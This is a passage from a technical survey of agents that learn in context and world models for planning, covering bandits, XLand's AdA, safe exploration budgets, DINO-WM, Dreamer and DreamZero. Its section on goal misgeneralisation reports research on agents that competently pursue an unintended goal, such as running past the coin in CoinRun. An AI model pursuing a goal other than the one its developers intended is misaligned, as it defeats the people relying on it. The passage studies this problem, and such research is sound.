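Here n indexes the histories, a_t is the action the original agent took at step t, o_t is what it observed, and h_(t−1) is everything before step t. The transformer then starts a new task with an empty context. It chooses an action, the result is added to the context, and it chooses again.

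The transformer improves because the agents in its training data were improving. Suppose the history shows an agent reaching the goal in 30% of its trials. The best prediction is that it will do slightly better next. When the transformer acts on that prediction, the slightly better result enters its context, and the next prediction builds on it. Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on runs by fully trained agents, which show no improvement, and in most tests it did not learn from its own attempts.

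In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room, observing only its own position. The key and the door can each be in any of 81 squares, which gives 6,561 possible tasks, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer did nearly as well as possible on mostly unseen tasks. It also needed fewer steps than the agents it had imitated. Those agents pooled the experience of up to 100 parallel copies, but the transformer trained on each copy's history separately, and each history contained the same progress in far fewer steps.

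Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four trials. A context much shorter than one trial contained no progress for the transformer to continue.

### A bandit outside the training range

An agent that has learned the best strategy for the two-armed bandit with rates of 90% and 10% pulls whichever arm is more likely to be the 90% one. As with the urns, each result shifts the odds by a factor of 9. Suppose the same agent then plays a bandit whose left arm pays 60% of the time and whose right arm pays 80%. If six of ten pulls on the left arm pay, its odds are 81 to 1 that the left arm is the 90% one. It therefore treats the right arm as paying 10% and keeps pulling left.

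The urn predictor made the same kind of error, but it kept seeing balls from the urn it had to predict. The agent's error makes it pull the left arm, so it misses the evidence about the right arm's true rate that would reveal the error. If it breaks ties at random, it settles permanently on the worse arm in about 23% of runs.

An older rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", avoids this trap. It adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, and the bonus grows while the arm goes unpulled:

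score of an arm = average payoff + √(2 ln t / T)

Here t is the total number of pulls and T is the number of pulls of that arm. If six of ten left pulls paid and a single right pull failed, the left arm scores 0.6 + 0.69 = 1.29 and the right arm scores 0 + 2.19 = 2.19, so the rule selects the right arm again.

Laskin and colleagues ran an experiment of this type with ten arms. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. An RL² agent learned well on bandits like those in training but failed on the reversed ones, whereas a transformer trained on UCB's learning histories did nearly as well as UCB itself. This is probably because maximising reward encourages an agent to rely on the odd-numbered arms, while UCB doesn't use the arms' numbers. The transformer is therefore safer when the pattern changes, but it wastes pulls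 on even-numbered arms while the pattern holds.

### The XLand adaptive agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the approach of RL² on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, used a transformer as its memory and trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world of coloured objects. Hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet, so a sphere and a cube might turn into a pyramid when they come close together. AdA received its goal, such as holding a black cube, in coded form, so it had less to work out than a player of ARC-AGI-3.

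AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Each task allowed one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds. A curriculum favoured tasks with high estimated regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Regret is low both for tasks the agent has mastered and for impossible ones.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks with games and layouts not seen in training, and on 58 hand-designed tasks. Of the hand-designed tasks, 30 were for one player and 28 for two. AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of the generated single-player tasks. In one hand-designed task, combining the right pair of objects creates the goal object, and combining the wrong pair destroys both. AdA tried combinations until one worked, then repeated it more efficiently in later trials.

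For comparison, 100 people played the 30 single-player tasks after practising on 23 others. Median scores rose with the number of trials for both AdA and the people, at least as steeply for AdA. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The results show adaptation at human speed inside one kind of world, in which the agent had trained for 100 billion steps.

People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one called Spacer Tool, the player must bring two objects close together by pushing them with a third, because lifting or touching either one destroys it. Tasks that need a tool in this way are extremely rare in XLand. AdA also failed a task in which the player has to turn an object into something safe to carry and then change it back. Demonstrations by a human expert in the first trial did not help AdA on these two tasks, although they did help on several simpler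 ones.

These failures show a limit of adapting by trial and error. If a solution takes three unusual actions in a row, and the policy gives each a probability of 1%, the sequence comes up by chance once in a million attempts on average. The context then almost never contains a success for the agent to build on.

AdA also did not explore more when it had more trials. Its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it was told it had one or eight. Exploring the same amount may be the best policy for these tasks. But the team notes that AdA trained on discounted reward from every trial, which may have taught it not to give up early reward for information, as a low γ does in the three-armed bandit.

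### Histories that are too long or out of date

AdA, trained on at most six trials per task, stopped improving after 13 trials. The team then trained a version on up to 24 trials per task and lengthened its memory from 1,800 steps to 7,200, enough to hold 24 of the longest trials. This version kept adapting for more than 30 minutes. Lengthening the memory without training on more trials didn't help, because the agent had never learned to use the extra memory.

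Doubling the context of a standard transformer roughly quadruples the computation because of attention. Keeping only the agent's most recent steps limits the computation but discards the early, exploratory part of its history. Zighem and Vie (2026) point out in *Position* that this part carries the most information about the environment.

One proposed summary of the agent's experience is for small environments in which the agent can always observe the full state. For each pair of state and action, the agent records how often it has tried the action there, the average reward, and how often each next state followed. With 25 states and 4 actions, this makes 100 rows of 27 numbers, however many trials the agent has run. The method doesn't work directly when the agent sees only part of the state, as in XLand, because the order of events then matters.

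A history can also become misleading if the environment changes. Suppose the agent with the 90% and 10% arms has pulled the left arm ten times and nine pulls paid. The odds that the left arm is the better one are then 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1. If the arms then swap probabilities, the agent needs eight more failures than payoffs to get back to even odds, which takes about ten pulls on average. An agent that counted only its last three pulls would switch after about two failures, but in a bandit that never changes, it would choose the wrong arm 2.8% of the time.

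*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys methods for changing environments, including ways to discard, compress or retrieve parts of an agent's history. Discarding old evidence can be a mistake, since an earlier situation may return and make it useful again. Run and Ding observe that many evaluations measure only success on held-out tasks or improvement with a longer context. An agent can do well on both and still recover slowly after a change. They recommend also measuring how quickly the agent recovers and how much outdated evidence harms it.

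### Exploring within a safety budget

An agent that learns in someone's kitchen has to be safe while it is still experimenting. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a cost signal as well as a reward, and require the expected cost of every trial to stay within a budget δ. During training they maximise

total reward − λ × (sum over trials of the expected cost above δ)

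If δ = 5 and three trials have expected costs of 8, 5 and 3, the excess is 3 + 0 + 0 = 3. The third trial's low cost doesn't offset the first trial's high cost. After each update, λ changes in proportion to the worst trial's cost minus δ, so it rises until the agent keeps every trial within the budget.

The user can set the budget at test time, and a larger budget makes the agent take more risks. Moeini and colleagues report higher rewards and lower costs than earlier methods, including on tasks whose goals and obstacles lay outside the training range. The guarantee covers only the average cost, so a single trial can exceed the budget, and the theory applies only to the training tasks.

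### Choosing the training tasks

Zighem and Vie argue that the field has neglected the most important choice, the distribution of training tasks. TabPFN showed that a well-designed generator of synthetic tables can replace real data. A program can generate random environments just as easily, but most researchers train on families of tasks that others built for different purposes.

To test their argument, they generated environments with up to a few dozen states, solved each one exactly, and simulated some exploration in it. They then trained a network to predict the best policy from the summary table. The following table shows the median number of trials the network needed to converge on two standard test problems, in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal. In FrozenLake, the grid has holes and the agent sometimes slips.

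| Environment | Trained network | UCB-VI, which plans with an estimated model | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 3 × 3 | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

The comparison favours the network because its training environments included grids with sparse rewards, while the other two methods had no such preparation. Zighem and Vie also expect the network to struggle in environments much larger than those it was trained on.

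In the XLand experiments, the choice of training tasks affected how well agents adapted. A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million. When every task took place in the same empty room, making the network larger eventually lowered its score, but with varied landscapes larger networks kept improving. The choice of tasks seems to be only one of several bottlenecks, since an ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in XLand, and the largest transformer did worse than a small one unless it first imitated a trained teacher.

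### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent dodges obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored it.

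Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They formally define it as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a new setting, but a model that assumes it is pursuing some goal predicts its behaviour better than one that assumes it has none. An agent that just gets stuck has lost its skills instead. They also trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

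These agents had no memory and were not meta-learners, but meta-learners can fail for the same reason. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in training, so nothing favoured the intended goal. An agent with a memory could notice that reaching the end had earned nothing and look for the coin in the next trial. Training would encourage this only if the location of the reward varied between tasks.

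AdA had a milder version of the problem. In two otherwise identical tasks, it was better at finding a black cube on the left than a yellow cube on the right, even though it was given the goal each time. Showing it the route to the yellow cube once largely removed the difference.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. But in a maze game where the goal was always near the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the area where the goal could appear was quite large.

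*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in 1% of levels, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it in those levels. The agent still averages 9.9 points out of 10, so training that stops within 0.1 of the best average may produce it. But its regret on the rare levels is 10 points, so training that minimises the largest regret would rule it out. The paper proves a general version of this result. In its grid-world experiments, methods that chose training levels by regret produced more robust agents than random variation did, but didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

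Predicting which goal an agent will learn is harder. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 agents, in one or two stages, to find one or two kinds of coloured shape in mazes, and then offered them pairs of objects. The agents chose fairly consistently, and a single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would choose more often in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature matters more therefore seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

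Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If the two stages shared a feature, such as a colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Training on the right goal last may therefore not erase an earlier goal.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to more capable systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple agents, and that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. It reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recognised that saving lives and preventing suffering also mattered when given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. But explaining the right goal in a conversation is weaker evidence than pursuing it after long training on reward.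 A more direct test would be to train a language model agent on tasks where a simpler goal earns the same reward as the intended one, and then give it tasks where the two goals conflict.

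## Learning a simulator and testing plans inside it

An agent that learns by trial and error has to take a real action for every experiment, and it can't undo some of those actions, such as dropping a cup to see whether it breaks. An agent with a world model can run the experiment in its learned simulator first. If the simulator predicts well enough, the agent can succeed at something new on its first real attempt.

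### Learning to predict the next state

Training starts with a record of transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the observation that followed. The actions need not serve any particular task. Suppose a cart moves along a line and the record contains two transitions. At position 0, the action 1 moved the cart to 0.8, and at position 3, the action −2 moved it to 1.4. A model with a single weight w predicts

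next position = position + w × action

With w = 1, the model predicts position 1 both times, and its squared errors total 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Gradient steps lower this total to zero at w = 0.8.

An agent with a camera observes images instead of positions. Its world model usually has an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a predictor, which computes the next latent state from recent ones and the actions. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, took their encoder from DINOv2, an existing image model that describes each of the 14 × 14 patches of a picture with 384 numbers. They trained only the predictor, a transformer, with the loss

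L = ‖p(enc(o_(t−H)), …, enc(o_t), a_(t−H), …, a_t) − enc(o_(t+1))‖²

Here o_t is the image at step t, a_t is the action, H sets how far back the history goes, enc is the encoder and p is the predictor. The history matters because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving. On one test, the system succeeded 76% of the time with one past image and 92% with three.

If the encoder were trained too, this loss alone would favour an encoder that gives every image the same latent state, because the prediction would then always be right. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by keeping the encoder's weights fixed. Other systems train the encoder but also require the model to reconstruct the image from the latent state.

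### Searching for a plan

DINO-WM takes a picture of the desired outcome as its goal. It searches for actions with the cross-entropy method, which samples many plans at random and then samples more near the best ones.

1. Encode the current image as ẑ_0 and the goal image as z_g.
2. Draw N action sequences of length T from a normal distribution.
3. For each sequence, apply the predictor T times to get an imagined rollout that ends in ẑ_T.
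4. Score each sequence by its cost, C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖².
5. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost, and set the mean and spread of the distribution to theirs. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Carry out the first few actions of the final plan, observe the result, and return to step 1.

Engineers call the loop in step 6 model predictive control. Suppose the cart starts at 0, the goal is position 4, and the agent plans two actions. The agent draws five plans and scores them with w = 0.8.

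| Plan | Predicted final position | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 1.6 | 5.76 |
| 2, then 1 | 2.4 | 2.56 |
| 3, then 1 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2, then 4 | 4.8 | 0.64 |
| −1, then 2 | 0.8 | 10.24 |

The two best plans average 2.5 for both actions, which the model predicts will end exactly at 4. The agent takes the first action, which should move the cart to 2.0, but a patch of carpet stops it at 1.5. The planned second action would then take it to 3.5 at best. Because the agent plans again from 1.5, it raises the second action to 2.5 / 0.8, or about 3.1, and reaches the goal if the carpet has ended.

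### DINO-WM in six simulated environments

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on goals it had not trained for. In Maze, a ball with momentum has to reach a target. In Wall, a dot has to pass through a door into another room. In Reach, a two-jointed arm has to match a given pose, and in Push-T, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into position. In the last two environments, a simulated robot arm has to move a rope or gather about a hundred particles into a square.

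The DINO-WM paper compares its model with the world models IRIS, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, all four trained on the same recordings without rewards and used for planning. The first four columns show success rates over 50 start-goal pairs. The rope and particle columns show the distance between the final shape and the goal shape over 10 tests, so lower is better.

| World model | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T | Rope | Particles |
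|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% | 2.49 | 1.05 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.52 | 1.21 |
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The comparison puts TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage because it learns its representation from rewards, and none were available. DreamerV3 matched DINO-WM on the two navigation tasks but did worse on tasks that required controlling contact or a precise pose. Much of the difference comes from DINO-WM's use of patch features. When Zhou and colleagues replaced these with the single vector that DINOv2 produces to summarize a whole image, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%, probably because that vector loses the block's exact position.

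Replanning every few actions raised success from 74% to 96% on Wall and from 80% to 98% in the maze. The amount of data mattered even more, with success on Push-T rising from 8% with 200 recorded runs to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with 18,500. Those recordings were replays of expert demonstrations with added noise, so they contained plenty of useful pushing. An agent that moved at random in a harder environment might seldom touch the block, leaving its world model little to learn from.

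Zhou and colleagues also chose nearby Push-T goals, which the agent could reach within 25 steps. *SAGE* (2026) reports that DINO-WM succeeded on only 2% of Push-T goals 100 steps away when it searched 128 plans over six rounds. The paper's method, which trains a network to propose actions that lead to intermediate subgoals, raised this to 10.7%. For moving a cube with a robot arm, it raised success at 100 steps from 63.3% to 97.3%. Long plans are hard partly because prediction errors accumulate, and partly because the number of possible plans grows so quickly that random sampling rarely finds a good one.

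### When the search fails and the simulator does not

An attempt can fail because the simulator predicted wrongly or because the planner missed a good plan. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) estimates the planner's share of the failures for DINO-WM and similar models. These models take actions as input in blocks of five, and the actions in their training data vary mostly between blocks. The standard planner, however, draws all five actions in a block independently.

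Suppose each action is a movement to the left or right with variance 1. The average of five independent draws has a variance of only 1/5, because movements in opposite directions mostly cancel. The planner therefore samples many jittery plans and few that move far in one direction over a whole block. Drawing one action per block and holding it for all five steps restores the full variance. This change raised success in all nine combinations of model and test, and the paper attributes 55% of the failures reported earlier to the search (at least 38%, at 95% confidence). A world model's benchmark score therefore depends partly on the planner used with it.

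Search is also slow. Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds for one plan, with 100 samples in each of 10 rounds. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports that DINO-WM's planner took 7.7 hours on 50 Push-T problems, about nine minutes each, and solved 92% of them. A planner that scores plans by their estimated likelihood solved 90% in 50 minutes, or one minute each, which is still far too slow for a robot that has to catch something.

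### Training a policy inside the simulator

Dreamer is a series of agents, and its third version supplied one of the world models above. The agents do most of their computation during training instead of when they choose an action. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes the method, which uses a policy network, called the actor, and a critic, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow from a given state.

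1. Act in the real environment and store the results.
2. Train the world model on the stored sequences to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the trial continues, and to reconstruct the image.
3. Start from stored states and let the actor choose actions inside the world model, which produces imagined rollouts.
4. Train the critic to predict the total reward of these rollouts, and train the actor to choose actions that raise it.
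5. Return to step 1 with the improved actor.

Suppose an imagined rollout gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the critic values its last state at 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the rollout's value is 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 5 ≈ 4.46. If the critic valued the starting state at 4, the rollout went better than expected, so training makes the actor more likely to repeat the actions it took.

The trained actor chooses an action in a single pass, without search. It handles only the tasks it was trained on, so a new reward requires more training, although that training can take place inside the learned model. A planner can take on a new goal immediately but needs more computation at every decision.

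According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds from recorded gameplay alone, and did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had used 100 times as much data. Training on imagined rollouts also gave better results than imitating the recorded players. Both agents trained on the game in which they were tested, so these results show how efficiently they learned a known task.

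### New starting states and new goals

Once a world model's weights are fixed, information about an unfamiliar case can reach the model only through its inputs, and can reach the planner only through the score it gives to predictions. The most direct input is the starting state, which the encoder computes from the camera image. The rollouts begin from that state.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in environments that differed from those in training. They moved the wall and door to new positions, replaced the block in Push-T with new shapes after training on four others, and gave the robot arm fewer than half the usual number of particles.

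| Unseen environment | DINO-WM | DreamerV3 | DINOv2 summary vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wall and door positions | 82% | 76% | 64% |
| New block shapes | 34% | 18% | 18% |
| Fewer particles (distance, lower is better) | 0.63 | 1.53 | 1.36 |

A model that has learned how doors and walls work can use the door's position, which the camera shows. The camera also shows a new block's shape, but the agent needs to know how the block will turn when something pushes one of its corners. Zhou and colleagues suspect that four training shapes were too few for the model to infer the physical properties that determine this. A third of attempts succeeded, which is weak evidence that the model learned a general rule for pushing.

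To pursue a new goal, the planner only has to change the target in its cost. But a goal image specifies more than the user may care about. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) explains that the official Push-T test also requires the pusher to end where it appears in the image, so an agent can place the block correctly and still fail. The latent distance also combines the block, the pusher and the background in proportions that nobody chose. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, adding a second image of the same goal state, taken from a different configuration, raised DINO-WM's success rate from 92% to 98%.

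### New rewards

Some tasks have no final image, or have many acceptable ones. Many outcomes satisfy "tidy the table", for example, and a reward can score all of them. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) get the reward from an existing vision-language model, which can estimate from images and a sentence whether a task is going well. They apply this reward to vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies built by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further to output movements.

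Wang and colleagues' method, RAW-Dream, trains a world model on varied robot behaviour that isn't tied to a particular task. Given a new task, a vision-language-action (VLA) model acts inside the world model, a vision-language model scores the imagined rollouts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the VLA's weights. Neither the world model nor the vision-language model needs data from the new task. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains in simulation and on real robots.

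The world model may predict an outcome that wouldn't happen, and the judge may give a high score to an outcome that only looks right. Training pushes the policy towards either mistake if it raises the score. Wang and colleagues add a check that discards unreliable rollouts, and they say the main things to improve are the accuracy of the world model and of the reward.

### Written rules

A picture of a game's first screen doesn't show which character is dangerous. Nguyen and Lee (2025) give the world model this information as text in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*. In their test game, MESSENGER, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid has to collect a message from one character and deliver it to another while avoiding an enemy. A manual gives the characters' roles in sentences such as "the ferry chasing you is an enemy", and the roles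 change from game to game.

The sentences identify characters partly by their movement, so the system measures whether each one is approaching. It takes the dot product of the direction from the agent to the character and the character's direction of travel. If the agent is at (2, 2) and the ferry moves from (6, 2) to (5, 2), the directions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their dot product is −1, so the ferry is heading straight for the agent. A character moving directly away gets +1. An attention mechanism compares this movement history and the character's symbol with each sentence, then places the meaning of the best match at the character's position on the grid.

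The rest follows DreamerV3, with some changes. The world model learns to use the manual to predict what happens next, and the policy trains on the model's imagined rollouts. In a new game, the policy reads the new manual and acts without search. The table shows win rates in unseen games, alongside the best competing result for each stage.

| Stage | Nguyen and Lee's system | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
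| Short games of four steps | 100% | 88% |
| Three characters, same movement patterns as in training | 96.6% | not reported |
| Three characters, new movement patterns | 51.6% | 95% |
| Five characters | 35.0% | 32% |

The third row shows the weakness. In all the training games for that stage, one character chased the agent, one fled and one stood still. In the test, all three might chase. Although the manual describes this in familiar words, the win rate was about half that with familiar patterns. A competitor that had trained on easier stages first, and did not use a world model, handled the change much better. Another, which has a mechanism to counter misleading regularities in the training data, won 76% of its games. Training on more varied movement seems to help too. On a related set of games with several movement combinations in training, Nguyen and Lee's system scored 1.16 in the hardest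 setting, compared with 0.62 for the best version of an earlier system that also learned from expert demonstrations.

They then tested whether training on imagined rollouts could prepare the agent for a specific new game before it played. The world model generated 60 rollouts at a time from the first screen and the manual, and the policy trained on them for up to 2,000 updates. The average score rose from 1.448 to 1.451 with three characters and from −0.11 to −0.01 with five. The gain with five characters was smaller than the uncertainty in the result, so the evidence that this training helps is slight.

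### Predicting the video and the actions together

All the systems so far predict what follows from a given action. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead built DreamZero, a robot model that predicts both a video of the task being done and the movements that go with it. They started from a model with 14 billion weights that generates video from an image, and trained it further on about 500 hours of data from a two-armed robot working in 22 places, such as homes, shops and offices.

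The model learns the probability of a future video and a sequence of actions together, which splits into two parts:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The video part predicts what it would look like for the robot to carry out the instruction. The action part predicts the movements that would make the robot's arms move as they do in the video. One network learns both. During training, it receives the correct video and actions mixed with random noise, and it predicts the correct values minus the noise. For an action with a correct value of 0.8 and noise of −0.4, a mixture of one quarter signal and three quarters noise is −0.1, and the network should predict 1.2. To generate actions, the network starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the direction it predicts.

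DreamZero generates about 1.6 seconds of video and movement at a time. After the robot has moved, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so mistakes in the video don't build up over successive predictions. A straightforward version took 5.7 seconds per prediction. Caching, faster hardware and a training method that allows a single denoising step reduced this to 0.15 seconds.

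The model generates a single future and carries it out, without searching over alternative plans and comparing their results. Unlike DINO-WM, it can't predict the result of an arbitrary action supplied by the user, so it isn't a world model in the same sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use "world model" for simulators, video generators, and models that predict observations and actions jointly.

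Ye and colleagues further trained DreamZero and two leading VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, on the same robot data and compared them in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. Scores measure average progress through a task, so a robot that grasps the right object and then drops it still gets partial credit.

| Test on the two-armed robot | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
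|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% | near 0% |
| Ten tasks absent from the training data | 39.5% | 16.3% | under 1% |

DreamZero scored more than twice as high as the best VLA in both rows. The new tasks included ironing, painting with a brush and untying shoelaces. Whatever the instruction, the VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it, which is what most of their training consisted of.

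Progress is a more generous measure than task completion. Ye and colleagues also counted completed attempts on a second robot, which had one arm, giving each model two attempts at each of 20 new tasks. DreamZero scored 49% for progress but completed only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with 5 and 3 for the two VLAs. Forty attempts per model is a small sample for a claim about generality.

The tasks were unseen only in the sense that the robot had no record of its own movements for them. The video model had trained on web-scale video, which very probably shows people ironing and untying shoelaces. The method is meant to work this way, with the model learning how things move from video and needing robot data only to connect that knowledge to the robot's motors. Twelve minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks raised progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%, but these results no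 longer meet the strict zero-shot condition.

Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video, which the robot followed faithfully. A smaller video model, with 5 billion weights, hallucinated more and scored 21% on simple tasks, compared with 50% for the full model under the same training. VLAs of both sizes scored 0% in that comparison, so size alone does not explain the results. Data variety also helped, as the model scored 50% after training on 500 hours of varied data and 33% after 500 hours of repetitive data.

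DreamZero and the VLAs differ in several ways, including what their starting models had trained on. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of prediction by adding various kinds of it to VLAs within one framework. Predicting the future improved on action-only training in several settings, most clearly for long tasks and moving scenes. No single way of adding prediction was best in every setting, which makes it hard to credit DreamZero's margin to prediction alone.

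*World Action Planner* (2026) also combines search with large robot models. A vision-language model proposes movements, a world model predicts their results, and the robot then chooses one movement and refines it. The paper finds that this works better than having the same system carry out its first proposal directly, so the improvement comes from prediction and search.

### Zombies, angels and killer blocks

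In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025), the Obelisk Team at the Astera Institute used a small artificial world, removed one combination of elements from training, and built a test that depends on that combination. This guaranteed that nothing like the new task was in the training data, which can't be guaranteed in a robot test.

The world is a 9 × 9 grid. Zombies follow the agent, which loses points when they touch it. Angels wander at random and kill any zombie they touch, which earns the agent 2 points. A killer block can destroy one zombie, cow or diggable wall, and then disappears. In training, the agent meets zombies, angels and killer blocks in pairs, but never all three in the same task.

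In the test, the agent stands in the open with four zombies and one killer block. Angels are shut in one room behind a diggable door, and a cow is in another. Using the block on a zombie leaves three others, and using it on the cow's door gains nothing. The best plan is to break the angels' door, because the angels then kill all four zombies for 8 points.

The agent first gets three imagined trials of 30 steps, each starting from the same initial state. Only the fourth trial, in the real environment, counts towards its score. As in RL², the agent's hidden state carries over from one trial to the next, but the first three trials run inside a simulator, so the agent starts the fourth without having seen the real test task played.

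A network trained this way might ignore the imagined trials and rely on habits stored in its weights. To discourage this, the team regularly generated new tasks, ran the agent on them, and measured how much better it did in the last trial than in the first. They added the 10% of new tasks with the largest improvement to the training set and dropped the existing tasks with the smallest, so the set filled up with tasks on which rehearsal helps.

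Zombies and angels don't always move the same way, so the world model had to handle randomness. If a zombie goes left half the time and right half the time, a model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average, a faint zombie on each side. The team avoided this by encoding each transition as one of 4,096 codes and training a second network to predict the probability of each code. The model samples one code from those probabilities and decodes it, so each rollout shows a whole zombie on one side.

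In the test, the agent rarely broke the angels' door in its first imagined trial, but did so increasingly often in later ones. As training went on, its score on this task fell in the first trial and rose in the final one. To test whether the imagined trials caused the choice, the team changed the reward the trained agent received in those trials when an angel killed a zombie, and counted how often it opened the angels' door in the real trial.

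| Imagined reward when an angel kills a zombie | Share of agents that freed the angels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.61 |
| −4 | 0.25 |

Only the agent's experience in rehearsal had changed, so rehearsal must have influenced the decision. The 0.61 makes some sense, since dead zombies can't hurt the agent and freeing the angels is still useful at a reward of 0. At −4, freeing them loses the agent up to 16 points, so the remaining 0.25 suggests that some of the behaviour is a habit that rehearsal did not override.

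These experiments provide limited evidence about learned simulators. The agent rehearsed in the true simulator during training and used the learned world model only in the main test. The reward experiment also used the true simulator, so its results are for an agent with perfect predictions. The agent opened the right door less often with its own world model than with the true simulator. The team attributed most of this drop in performance to the network that predicts the next code, because the agent did about as well as with the true simulator when it received the correct codes.

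The agent's best average score was well below the optimum of 8. The result still shows that a network can learn to use rehearsal on a combination it has not seen before, which is more than most tests of new levels or layouts establish. But there was only one kind of test task, with the two rooms sometimes swapped, so the result doesn't show how widely the ability extends.

### Whether a general agent must contain a world model

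DreamZero and the VLAs have no separate simulator to search in. But in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove from four premises that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design.

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the full state.
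- A goal is a list of conditions that the agent has to meet in order, each now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine or alert an engineer". The depth n is the length of the longest list.
- The agent takes a goal and its history as input and always responds to the same input with the same action.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. With δ = 0.1, if the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 54% of the time.

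From these it follows that someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its first action can calculate every transition probability P approximately, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that moving forward in a slippery corridor succeeds 70% of the time, but the tester doesn't know this number. The tester offers the agent a bet, in the form of a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can press a left button and then succeed at most r times in its next ten attempts to move forward, or press a right button and then succeed more than r times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome.

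| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The tester can infer from the switch between 6 and 7 that the success rate lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow this range, but an agent with δ > 0 may switch a little early or late, which widens it. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001.

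The agent's policy must contain the probabilities, since anyone can work them out from its choices. An agent that only pursues immediate outcomes needs far less information. If one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 10%, the best choice is the first button, as it would be if the rates were 60% and 40%. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the actual probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's policy.

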